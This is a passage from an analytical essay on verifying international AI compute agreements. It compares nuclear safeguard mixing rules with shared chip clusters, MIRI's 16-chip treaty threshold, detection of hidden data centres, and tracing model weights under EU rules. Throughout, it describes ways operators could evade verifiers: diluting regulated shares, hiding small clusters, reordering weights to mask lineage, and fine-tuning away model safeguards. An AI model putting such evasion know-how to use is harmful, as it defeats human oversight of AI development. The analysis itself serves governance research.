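in the month. That is more than twice the estimate given earlier for training DeepSeek-V3. After the expansion, the unregulated capacity rises to about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just as the verifier loses sight of it. By contrast, a cluster of 100 chips with 30 on regulated work would be fully covered, although its other 70 chips would need more than eight years to do what the 7,000 could do in a month. A threshold set by absolute capacity avoids this, because adding chips can only bring a cluster closer to it.

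A government could also drop the share. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would let countries keep using AI chips as long as supervision can verify that the use is safe. This follows the logic of the comprehensive nuclear agreements, which leave little unsafeguarded material to mix.

### Covering a fraction, or an equivalent

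In a reactor, plutonium from both kinds of fuel forms one product, and inspectors take a fraction of it. A cluster's customers mostly produce separate things, so 30% of the example cluster's output is just the regulated work, which the verifier could check anyway. Adding 1,000 chips lowers the regulated share to about 27%, but the total rises to 7.92 million chip-hours, so the regulated amount is still 2.16 million. A proportional rule therefore gives the operator no reason to dilute the share, but it leaves the other 7 × 10^24 FLOP unchecked.

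If the reactor rule were applied to the cluster, its jump at 0.3 would greatly reward a tiny change, because one additional chip would cut the covered chip-hours from 7.2 million to 2.16 million.

A verifier could make a proportional rule more effective by treating the fraction as a sampling rate and checking 30% of all jobs at random, regardless of who ran them. If someone split a forbidden training run into ten jobs, and the verifier selected each job independently, the chance that all ten would go unchecked would be 0.7^10, or about 3%. A single-job run would go unchecked 70% of the time. Sampling would also subject some unregulated customers to checks, which a strict proportional rule avoids.

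The reactor comparison fits better when the obligation attaches to the chips rather than the job. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could buy large numbers of advanced chips if they made verifiable commitments about how they handle them. Suppose a country bought 3,000 chips on these terms, added 7,000 it had made itself, and trained one model on all of them. Safeguarded and unsafeguarded inputs would go into a single product, much as they do in a reactor. Inspectors can set aside 30% of a batch of plutonium, but they would have to cover the whole model or none of it, because each weight depends on calculations from the whole cluster.

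Substitution would let the operator remove the regulated 30% from inspection by offering 3,000 equivalent chips elsewhere. The verifier would have to compare capacity over the same 30 days, because nobody can store this month's computing for next month. It would also have to compare quality, since the IAEA did not accept a large amount of natural uranium in place of a smaller amount of enriched uranium. Similarly, 3,000 chips scattered among a hundred sites are a poor replacement for 3,000 with fast links between them, although they supply as many chip-hours.

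Even a perfect match is useful only for some agreements. An exchange can work under an agreement that limits how much computing a state may keep outside inspection, because it leaves that total unchanged. But if the agreement forbids a particular kind of training, a state could use an exchange to move the suspect job out of the verifier's sight and substitute an innocent one. The verifier has to examine a training run itself to learn what it did, whereas one kilogram of uranium-235 can substitute for another.

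### Covering the cluster only while regulated work runs

Under a campaign rule, the verifier needs to know when each regulated job starts and ends, but not its share of the computing. Coverage depends heavily on how the operator schedules the work. If the job uses 3,000 chips throughout the month, all 7.2 million chip-hours are open to inspection. If the operator runs the same job on all 10,000 chips for nine days, coverage falls to 2.16 million chip-hours and the cluster is free of inspection for the remaining 21 days, so operators would have a good reason to bunch regulated work together.

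The verifier would need to notice changes of use quickly, which may be feasible. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), a monitor of the current drawn by a GPU took a median of three seconds to detect prohibited training that alternated with declared inference. Ending a campaign cleanly is harder. A reprocessing plant washes out its equipment, but a training run leaves saved copies of the unfinished model in storage, and the operator could resume training from one of them after the inspectors left. The equivalent of a wash-out would have to clear the chips' memory and account for every saved copy.

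In the example, the regulated work itself stays open to inspection under every rule except substitution, which replaces it:

| Rule | What the verifier measures | Chip-hours covered in 30 days | After adding 1,000 unregulated chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact rule | Whether any regulated work ran | 7.2 million | 7.92 million |
| Share threshold of 30% | Regulated share of available chip-hours | 7.2 million | 2.16 million |
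| Proportional rule | Regulated share of available chip-hours | 2.16 million | 2.16 million |
| Substitution | Quantity and quality of the replacement | 2.16 million elsewhere | 2.16 million elsewhere |
| Campaign rule | Start and end of regulated work | 2.16 to 7.2 million | 2.16 to 7.92 million |

### Where chips differ from uranium

Sastry and colleagues compare computing with uranium. Enrichment and AI training are both expensive and slow, and both lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses. However, they point out that data is the material being processed and chips do the processing, so a chip resembles a centrifuge and a data centre resembles an enrichment plant.

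The IAEA's mixing rules have no special procedure for an enrichment plant, and Annex II explicitly excludes such plants from its definition of a conversion plant. A safeguarded enrichment plant would therefore fall under the general rule for everything a safeguarded plant produces or processes. Anyone who relies on the centrifuge comparison should consider the rules for whole plants before applying a ratio meant for fuel.

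Nuclear accounting also assumes that material remains unless someone uses it up or moves it. Inspectors compare what is in a plant with the records, and a shortfall is a warning. They can count chips in the same way, but they cannot count chip-hours after the fact. An inspector who finds all 10,000 chips in place learns nothing about the 5.04 million chip-hours that unregulated customers used last month, so someone must record the use as it happens. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), providers already record power draw and network use for commercial reasons, in addition to the chip-hours they bill, although the operator who keeps those records may have a motive to falsify them.

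The premise that mixing is irreversible applies less well to computing. Unlike plutonium from two kinds of fuel, two customers' jobs remain separate on a cluster, and the operator can tell them apart even though the verifier cannot. This weakens the argument for covering the whole cluster permanently. Nuclear inspectors follow a whole reprocessing campaign only as a fallback, and better monitoring could let verifiers measure computing jobs separately. The main exception is a single model trained on both safeguarded and unsafeguarded chips.

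A finished model carries no mark of the chips that produced it, so tracing it back to them also depends on records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier timestamps all traffic into and out of a data centre and stores a short code, called a hash, for each piece. The operator must later show that its declared jobs match the hashes. If this worked, a verifier could link results to jobs more closely than an inspector can link plutonium to a fuel rod, and would rely less on a ratio. The proposal does not address whether the declared jobs are lawful or how to find chips hidden elsewhere.

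Finally, nuclear safeguards depend on the idea that a certain amount of material is dangerous. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the aim of the comprehensive agreements as the timely detection of diversion of "significant quantities". Analysts also use breakout time, the minimum time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. A rough equivalent for the cluster is the time needed to match the computation behind DeepSeek-V3, which 7,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could do in about two weeks. A verifier who reviewed the accounts every 30 days could therefore be too late.

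Nobody can supply an agreed number of operations that marks danger. Sastry and colleagues expect better algorithms and hardware to gradually let developers with less computing reach capabilities that once required a great deal. A limit that was right when negotiators chose it would therefore become too generous, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb is far more stable.

### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

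Supporters of nuclear-style control usually argue from the scale of the danger. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Daalder finds it inconsistent that governments forbid companies to own nuclear weapons but leave AI almost entirely unregulated, even though the head of Anthropic has compared the most powerful systems to weaponisable nuclear material. The scale of the danger is a reason for strict control of some kind, but it does not establish that the methods used to account for uranium would work on computing.

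The main published case against the comparison is AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They first object that AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and the technology's most important geopolitical use is the bomb. On a shared cluster, this objection is strongest against the contact rule, which could expose thousands of ordinary businesses to inspection because of one customer. But nuclear inspectors also had to work inside commercial plants, and the IAEA rules require safeguards to avoid hampering economic development, protect commercial secrets and use as few inspections as necessary. Sastry and colleagues similarly want to exclude small-scale computing. The breadth of AI's uses is therefore a good reason to keep coverage narrow,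 but a weaker reason to have none.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken advanced chips to China, competitors may eventually end the concentration of chip production, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Sastry and colleagues had already given the best reply to part of this argument, which is that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list, while some steps in chip production depend on a single company. Smuggling is a bigger problem for a regime that must find every chip than for a mixing rule, which applies to a cluster the verifier already knows about. But a mixing rule is of little use if the operator can easily move regulated work to an unknown cluster.

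The objection that model weights can be copied is harder to answer. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a generally usable capability. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on an analysis in *Foreign Affairs*, says authorities can track nuclear material far better than the components of an AI system. Sastry and colleagues accept that released weights undermine controls on chips, but see this as a reason to strengthen cybersecurity and put controls in place before dangerous weights become widely available. That is reasonable for models still in training, but rules about the cluster cannot retrieve a model that others have already downloaded.

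The last objection in the AI Frontiers article is that even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's strategic position, whereas an AI system's usefulness rises gradually with performance. The article allows that superintelligence might change this, but regards it as unproven. One could reply that regulators often set limits on continuous quantities, and that the 0.3 ratio was such a limit. But a limit that doesn't correspond to a threshold of danger needs some other justification, such as the cost of inspection, and negotiators would probably have to revise it often.

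These objections count against copying nuclear institutions, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, argues that copying is only one use of the comparison. In her review of 43 works, she finds that researchers also use nuclear history as a source of concepts, of warnings about what fails, and of precedents for ambitious proposals, none of which requires the two technologies to be closely alike. On this view, finding that a share threshold rewards an operator for buying chips is useful in itself. Critics could fairly answer that an analogy that is useful whether it succeeds or fails gives little guidance on what to adopt. Hatz's argument justifies studying the 0.3 rule but not putting it into a treaty.

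Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 inspection tools one at a time rather than asking whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI". She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by developers as moderately feasible. An itemised inventory of a data centre's hardware gets a low rating because no central body has the power to demand it, not because the chips would be difficult to list.

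That low rating may be too pessimistic for rules within one country, since Chinese operators already report their computing capacity to the state. It is harder to dispute for international rules. With an inventory, the verifier in the example would know only the number of chips, 10,000. To calculate the 30% share, the verifier would still need a trustworthy record of who used the chips and for how long.

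## Size thresholds that bring a whole cluster under monitoring

Under a rule based on total capacity, a verifier adds up a cluster's chips, and the whole cluster comes under monitoring if the sum passes a limit. The verifier needs no record of who used the chips. The fullest version of such a rule is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and some AI research to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely. Scher and his colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

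### What counts as one cluster

The draft's central term, "covered chip cluster", originally meant "any set of AI chips or networked cluster with aggregate effective computing capacity" above that of 16 H100s. The draft converts other chips into H100-equivalents, so the limit is about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers.

Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if their operator has networked them at any speed to work on the same job. One of the draft's examples is three servers in one building with eight H100s each. Two such servers would hold exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition.

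Suppose a firm keeps ten H100s in each of two towns, with a 10-gigabit-per-second link between them, and runs separate jobs at each site. Neither site is a covered cluster. If the firm upgraded the link to 40 gigabits per second, the two sites would become one cluster of 20 chips, and monitoring would apply at both. The same would happen if the firm kept the slow link but trained a single model across both sites. MIRI says it set the threshold at 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links AI hardware normally uses.

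The threshold doesn't depend on who owns the chips or what they are for. Two unrelated tenants with ten H100s each in the same building would apparently form a cluster of 20, even if their machines never exchanged data. Negotiators would probably have to settle what "physically co-located" means for adjoining buildings, or for a large commercial site with dozens of tenants.

### Every chip, whatever its job

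Article V of the draft requires each country to keep all its covered clusters in facilities it has declared to the coalition, and to open the AI chips in them to monitoring. The draft defines AI chips to include those used for inference as well as training. In the earlier example of a cluster of 10,000 H100s, the verifier could therefore monitor the 70% of chip-hours that served unregulated customers as well as the other 30%.

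Under monitoring, a hospital that rents part of the cluster could keep using existing models, private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. A small firm with 24 H100s in its own server room might have to move them to a larger facility and use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues do not consider very onerous because cloud customers already work that way. They concede that verification could leak sensitive information, a risk the hospital would bear even though it had not trained any models.

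Countries would have 120 days to find their covered clusters and send the coalition a register of them, which they would update at least every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer of AI chips 14 days in advance. A broken chip would count as working until the coalition certified its destruction.

An operator could not easily leave the regime. Buying more chips would help only if the threshold were a share of the total, and Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to bring it below the limit. A seventeenth chip still brings the other 16 under monitoring, which gives an operator a reason to stop at 16. But stopping there keeps only 16 chips unmonitored, a much smaller reward than under the nuclear blending rule.

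Article V has no exception for military clusters, unlike the comprehensive nuclear agreements, which let a state withdraw uranium for a submarine. That may be hard to sustain, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that some states may refuse. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds that rivals must be able to check a state's claims about its chips, even if those claims are honest.

### Limits on training runs

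The draft separately limits training runs by total FLOP. It prohibits any run above 10^24 FLOP. A developer who plans a run between 10^22 and 10^24 must report it in advance, disclose the code and data, and obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. Further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these have public weights that nobody can recall, but the authors think a coalition could still prevent large modifications to them.

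The main training run of DeepSeek-V3, at roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would have exceeded the upper limit. A university could train a model with 10^21 FLOP on a shared cluster of 10,000 chips without asking permission, but the chips would still be monitored. Without monitoring, a verifier could not tell whether a job described as small really was small.

The limit on clusters supports the limits on training by making a large run on unmonitored chips very slow. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

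16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: 10^22 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^6 seconds, or about 15 days

Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: 10^24 / (8 × 10^15) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds, or about four years

Scher and colleagues give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Their definitions count every 8-bit operation in full, so their times are the better guide to how the draft would work.

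A set of chips too small for monitoring could pass the 10^22 FLOP limit in about a week. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* accepts this and relies on the 16-chip limit mainly to protect the prohibition at 10^24 FLOP. Reaching that level with so few chips would take about 730 days, which the paper calls "unprecedentedly long", and it says somebody might detect the run in that time.

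### Whether 16 chips is too few

One reader of the draft objected that the limit was much too low. The largest training runs at the time took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and 16 H100s at 50% utilisation would need 1,981 years to match one. No run of that size had yet caused a catastrophe. The reader suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about 50 years to train an equally capable model, even if algorithms became ten times more efficient.

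The reader's arithmetic is correct, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is 500 times the size of the smallest run the draft prohibits, which is 10^24 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a year, or in six months with 8-bit numbers. The disagreement is over whether the prohibition should start there.

MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but developers learn what a model can do only after training it, when it may be too late. Nobody knows how much computation is dangerous, so MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It also expects any agreement to take a year or two to come into effect, and better algorithms to make a model trained at the 10^24 limit more capable by then. Even so, it describes the limit as a gamble that this amount of training is not enough for superintelligence.

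Runs much larger than 10^24 FLOP had done no catastrophic harm, which is some evidence that this limit was well below the danger level with the methods used at the time, but weaker evidence about later methods. A low limit is easier to defend as a margin for improvements in algorithms than as an estimate of where the danger begins.

There are also practical reasons for setting the limit at 16. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many, and a few old games consoles would not exceed the limit. A lower limit would make clusters harder to find, but Scher and colleagues think the coalition might later have to reduce it to eight.

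Better algorithms put steady pressure on any such figure. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, a limit that starts at 16 chips must fall at the same rate to give the same protection:

N = 16 / g^t

where N is the number of chips and t the time in years. The draft's authors use a historical estimate of 3 for g, which brings the limit down to about five chips after one year and two after two years. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. At 60, the limit would be below one chip within a year, and monitoring would soon have to extend to ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

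To keep better algorithms from undermining the limits, the proposal would restrict research on them, which is likely to be more controversial than counting chips. The head of the coalition's technical body could also change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's governing council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. If either country refused, the limit would return to its previous level while algorithms continued to improve.

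The 16-chip limit is also aimed at training, and would do little to contain a dangerous model that already existed. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so to contain such a model the coalition would have to monitor even small clusters, which Barnett thinks might be prohibitively difficult.

### Many small clusters working together

A size threshold is simplest to apply when a large training run needs a large building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains why large runs are becoming less dependent on a single site. A run that needs 100,000 H100s might use 20 data centres with 5,000 each, and Google had already trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. If developers can pool smaller clusters, the verifier has to watch them too.

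*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this from a looser arrangement in which many volunteers contribute computing to a common project. It argues that if both spread, training would be harder to detect and to shut down. The looser arrangement is a particular problem for a treaty because there may be no single operator to hold responsible.

The MIRI draft already covers pooled clusters, because it counts chips that work on one job as a single cluster wherever they are. But this rule only helps once the verifier knows the sites are connected. An inspector who found one small site would see a lawful number of chips, and the owner could deny any link to other sites.

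MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges this gap and adds a limit on memory. Since April, the definition has covered any set of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more memory than 16 H100s have (1,280 gigabytes). Training a model takes a lot of memory, so the limit reduces how much each unmonitored site could contribute to a large run.

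A cluster of H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, reaches both limits at 16 chips. For chips with more memory, the new limit is stricter. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so ten H200s now form a covered cluster, even though their computing capacity is well under the limit. The change therefore brings some small lawful owners under monitoring, whether or not they ever train a model.

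MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier model on unregistered hardware and require five times as many sites. More sites mean more technicians who might report the operation and more places where an inspector might find it. The figures come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so they are less certain than the arithmetic for a single cluster. In May, MIRI followed the proposal with a full study of the problem, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026).

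If the memory limit proved insufficient, Barnett suggests lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but he warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic patterns, or give the task to intelligence agencies. He doubts that the internet providers' checks would always work against a competent adversary.

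### Where enforcement breaks down

A size threshold works only if the verifier can find the clusters above it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding hidden chips. They define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which it stops being effective, and argue that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden chips reaches this point first.

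The other two tasks depend much less on size. Inspectors can monitor each chip in a known facility, and as a last resort they can have the operator cut the power. New chips come from very few places, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and three firms make the fast memory they use. By contrast, inspectors have to find a hidden facility among ordinary buildings, and the number of candidates grows as the facility shrinks.

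Satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their cooling equipment. In one test, software that classifies satellite images identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a hotel. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because a small data centre uses no more power than many other businesses.

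Sales and company records can fill part of the gap. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown parties. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster. The bound is very generous because it assumes that one party holds every untraced chip. But knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI had traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, although it had looked only for large buildings.

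The gap between what a verifier can find and what the MIRI draft would require it to find is wide. A facility with 10,000 H100s is 625 times the size of the 16-chip limit. At 50% utilisation, it would reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (10,000 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 2 × 10^5 seconds

or a little over two days. Scher and colleagues themselves expect data centres of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a 16-chip limit "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

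Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. Better algorithms would also shrink dangerous runs toward sizes that satellites miss. A run that needed 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 in about two years if algorithms improved threefold annually, or in seven months at the sixtyfold rate.

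The figure of 10,000 rests on a single analysis of public information, and four missed data centres are a very small sample. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, which could stop enforcement before the technical limits do. In *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post about the paper, they take a position between people who think a pause requires only political will and people who think nobody can stop technical progress. That position seems to fit the evidence, which supports a breaking point but does not show exactly where it is.

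Concealment is mostly an indirect problem for shared clusters, since a commercial cloud advertises its services. Lowering the threshold mainly adds small lawful owners to the register, while a government that is hiding chips will not register them at any threshold. A low threshold still helps if an inspector finds an undeclared cluster of 200 chips, because the cluster's existence is a violation and the inspector need not prove what the owner used it for.

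### Thresholds in other drafts

American policy briefly included compute thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first working example. President Trump later revoked the order. Treaty drafts go much further, but their proposed thresholds differ widely.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI limits with those in three other proposals from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. "Regulated" in the table means monitoring for Scher and colleagues and licensing for Miotti and Aguirre. Miotti and Aguirre state their speed limits in FLOP per second, which the table converts to H100s at 10^15 FLOP per second per chip. The last column shows how long chips at the lower speed limit would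 take to complete a prohibited run at 50% utilisation.

| Draft | Training regulated above | Training prohibited above | Speed regulated above | Speed prohibited above | Time to a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | no limit given | 10^25 FLOP | no limit given | no limit given | not applicable |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s | no limit given | 4 years |
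| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 100 H100s | about 10,000 H100s | about 630 years |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | about 1,000 H100s | about 100,000 H100s | about 63 years |

Miotti and Aguirre would allow training runs up to 1,000 times larger than Scher and colleagues would. This lets them leave more computing unregulated while still keeping a prohibited run out of its reach for decades, but it creates a much greater risk that a permitted run turns out to be dangerous. Miotti's upper speed limit, about 10,000 H100s, is close to the smallest cluster size that satellites can reliably detect. Detection is doubtful at both lower speed limits.

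A speed threshold affects a shared cluster differently depending on whether it applies to the installed hardware or to each job. A cloud with 10,000 H100s has ten times the speed at which Aguirre's regulation begins, but if it serves thousands of small customers, each job may run far below that speed. A threshold for each job would exempt those customers, provided that the verifier could tell one job from another. Scher and colleagues count the hardware, so their verifier can decide whether a cluster needs monitoring without knowing anything about its jobs.

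## Model weights under mixed oversight

A verifier who monitors every chip in a cluster can still lose track of a model trained there, because the owner can copy its weights to another site within minutes. Where a store holds weights for both regulated and unregulated uses, the verifier therefore has to track files, and can't account for them by counting, as with chips or kilograms of uranium, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

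### Why nobody can safeguard 30% of a model

A company with ten copies of one model could satisfy a 30% proportional rule by opening three of them to inspection. It would give up nothing, because each of the other seven copies can do everything the inspected ones can. By contrast, a state that places 3 kg of its 10 kg of plutonium under safeguards has 3 kg less for bombs.

Dividing the file does not help either. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 5.5% of its weights for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so no fixed part of the file works by itself. An inspector who took custody of part of the file could stop the model from running, but only if no complete copy existed elsewhere.

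A share threshold is even easier to escape with model weights than on a cluster. If three of ten copies are under safeguards, the share is 30%. Making an eleventh copy outside safeguards lowers it to 27% and requires only some disk space. Substitution fails because an owner who hands over one copy still has the others.

Oversight of weights has little effect unless it reaches every copy. A harder question is how different a file must be before it counts as another model.

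### Copies, modified versions, mergers and imitations

An exact copy is the simplest case. A verifier can compare a hash of the regulated model with a hash of a suspect file. If the two codes match, the files are almost certainly identical, and oversight should follow the copy because the model has not changed. But altering a single weight changes the hash completely. Quantisation, which rounds the weights to shorter numbers to save memory, produces a model that behaves nearly the same but has a different hash, so a register based only on hashes would miss it.

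Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a small amount of new data. It normally changes the weights only slightly, so a verifier who has both the original and fine-tuned weights can compare them number by number. An owner can try to hide the connection by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs. The verifier must then find the matching order before comparing. Training logs and saved intermediate versions are simpler evidence, if the operator has kept them honestly.

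Whether oversight of a model should extend to a fine-tuned version depends on what the fine-tuning changed. A hospital might adapt a model to summarise patients' notes, while someone else might train the same model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Both versions would probably keep most of the original's abilities. Under a cautious rule, oversight would extend to a fine-tuned version unless whoever modified it showed that the dangerous ability was gone.

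Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often without any further training. In its simplest form, each new weight is an average:

w = a × w₁ + (1 − a) × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding weights of the two parents, and a is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the person merging them. A verifier with all three files can easily recover a, because the same value must fit billions of weights. However, a merged model with a = 0.3 may keep nearly all of one parent's dangerous skill or lose it entirely, and the verifier would have to test the model to find out. Calling it 30% regulated would therefore be misleading, whereas a percentage is meaningful for a uranium blend because the uranium-235 atoms keep their properties.

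In distillation, a developer puts many questions to one model and trains another on the answers, without copying any weights. Comparing the two models' weight files is useless for detecting this, since the models may differ in size and design. Better evidence comes from the first model's access records, which may show a customer collecting answers in bulk. According to TechSpot, Anthropic monitors public use of its model Claude Fable 5 for this. Similar phrasing in the two models' answers also suggests distillation, but both models could have learned it from the same public text.

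The case for automatic oversight is weakest for distillation. Much public text now comes from AI models, so a rule that followed outputs through every generation would soon cover almost every new model. The nuclear rules could follow produced material through all later generations because inspectors could measure it at each step. It makes more sense to base oversight of a distilled model on whether it has the ability that led to oversight of the original.

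| Relation to the regulated model | What it inherits | Evidence of descent | Should oversight follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | All the weights | Matching hashes | Yes |
| Fine-tuned version | Slightly changed weights | Comparison of files, training logs | Yes, unless the modifier shows that the dangerous ability has gone |
| Merged model | A combination of weights | Comparison with all the parents | Yes, until tests show that the ability did not carry over |
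| Model trained on outputs | Behaviour only | Access records, similar answers | Only if it has the same ability |

### The European one-third rule

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a "provider". A provider is broadly the organisation that develops such a model and puts it on the European market. Its duties include documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", a class meant for the most capable models, must also assess and reduce that risk and protect the model against theft.

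The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July of that year, fill the gap. The European Commission (2025) considers a modifier to be a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a change, it uses the ratio

r = C_m / C_o

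where C_m is the computation used for the modification and C_o the computation used to train the original. If r is greater than one third, the modifier counts as a provider.

DeepSeek-V3, with its main training run of roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, can serve as an example. At six FLOP per active weight per token:

Threshold: 3.3 × 10^24 / 3 = 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP

Data needed to reach it: 1.1 × 10^24 / (6 × 37 × 10^9) ≈ 5 trillion tokens

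Two thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak would take about 16 days to do this. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute to modify models.

If the modifier does not know how much computation went into the original and cannot estimate it, the fallback is a third of a fixed figure. That figure is 10^25 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP is among the most capable, and the Commission uses 10^23 FLOP to identify a general-purpose model.

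If DeepSeek had published no figures, a modifier of DeepSeek-V3 would face a threshold of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 150 billion tokens, 33 times stricter than the ordinary rule. For a systemic-risk model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the fallback threshold is ten times stricter. A modifier therefore rarely gains by claiming not to know the original model's training compute, but a developer that keeps its figures secret makes compliance harder for the companies that build on its model.

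The European ratio works differently from the nuclear figure of 0.3, although the two numbers are close. In a reactor, a larger safeguarded share brings more of the product under safeguards, whereas under the European rule a larger amount of new training gives the modifier duties of its own. The nuclear ratio also divides by the total, while the European one divides by the original model's computation alone, so a modification equal to a third of the original makes up a quarter of the combined computation.

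A modifier that crosses the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the new data. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

The rule applies only to parties other than the original provider. If that provider keeps training its own model, the result is still the same model, however much computation the training uses, and the provider's existing duties continue. The Commission adds that when a model is fine-tuned through an online service, who made the modification may depend on who controls the weights. A company that lets customers fine-tune a model but keeps the resulting weights might therefore remain responsible for every version.

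### What a test of computation misses

The Commission chose a relative threshold because an absolute limit would treat those who modify large models more harshly. Training a model on a fixed amount of data takes computation roughly in proportion to the model's size. Computation is also easier to estimate than a change in capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* stresses that most fine-tuning will not trigger the duties, which it presents as support for innovation. It also says that the guidelines are not legally binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

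But the amount of training is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour changes. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 100 million tokens would take

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 10^8 ≈ 2.2 × 10^19 FLOP

which is about 50,000 times below the threshold. That is probably far more data than anyone would need to change how the model answers a narrow class of requests. NTIA, the American government's telecommunications agency, noted in a 2024 report that hostile users can remove the protections from an openly released model by fine-tuning it. It also expected the gap between the cost of customising a model and the cost of training one to widen. If it does, the most worrying modifications will fall even further below a threshold based on the cost of training.

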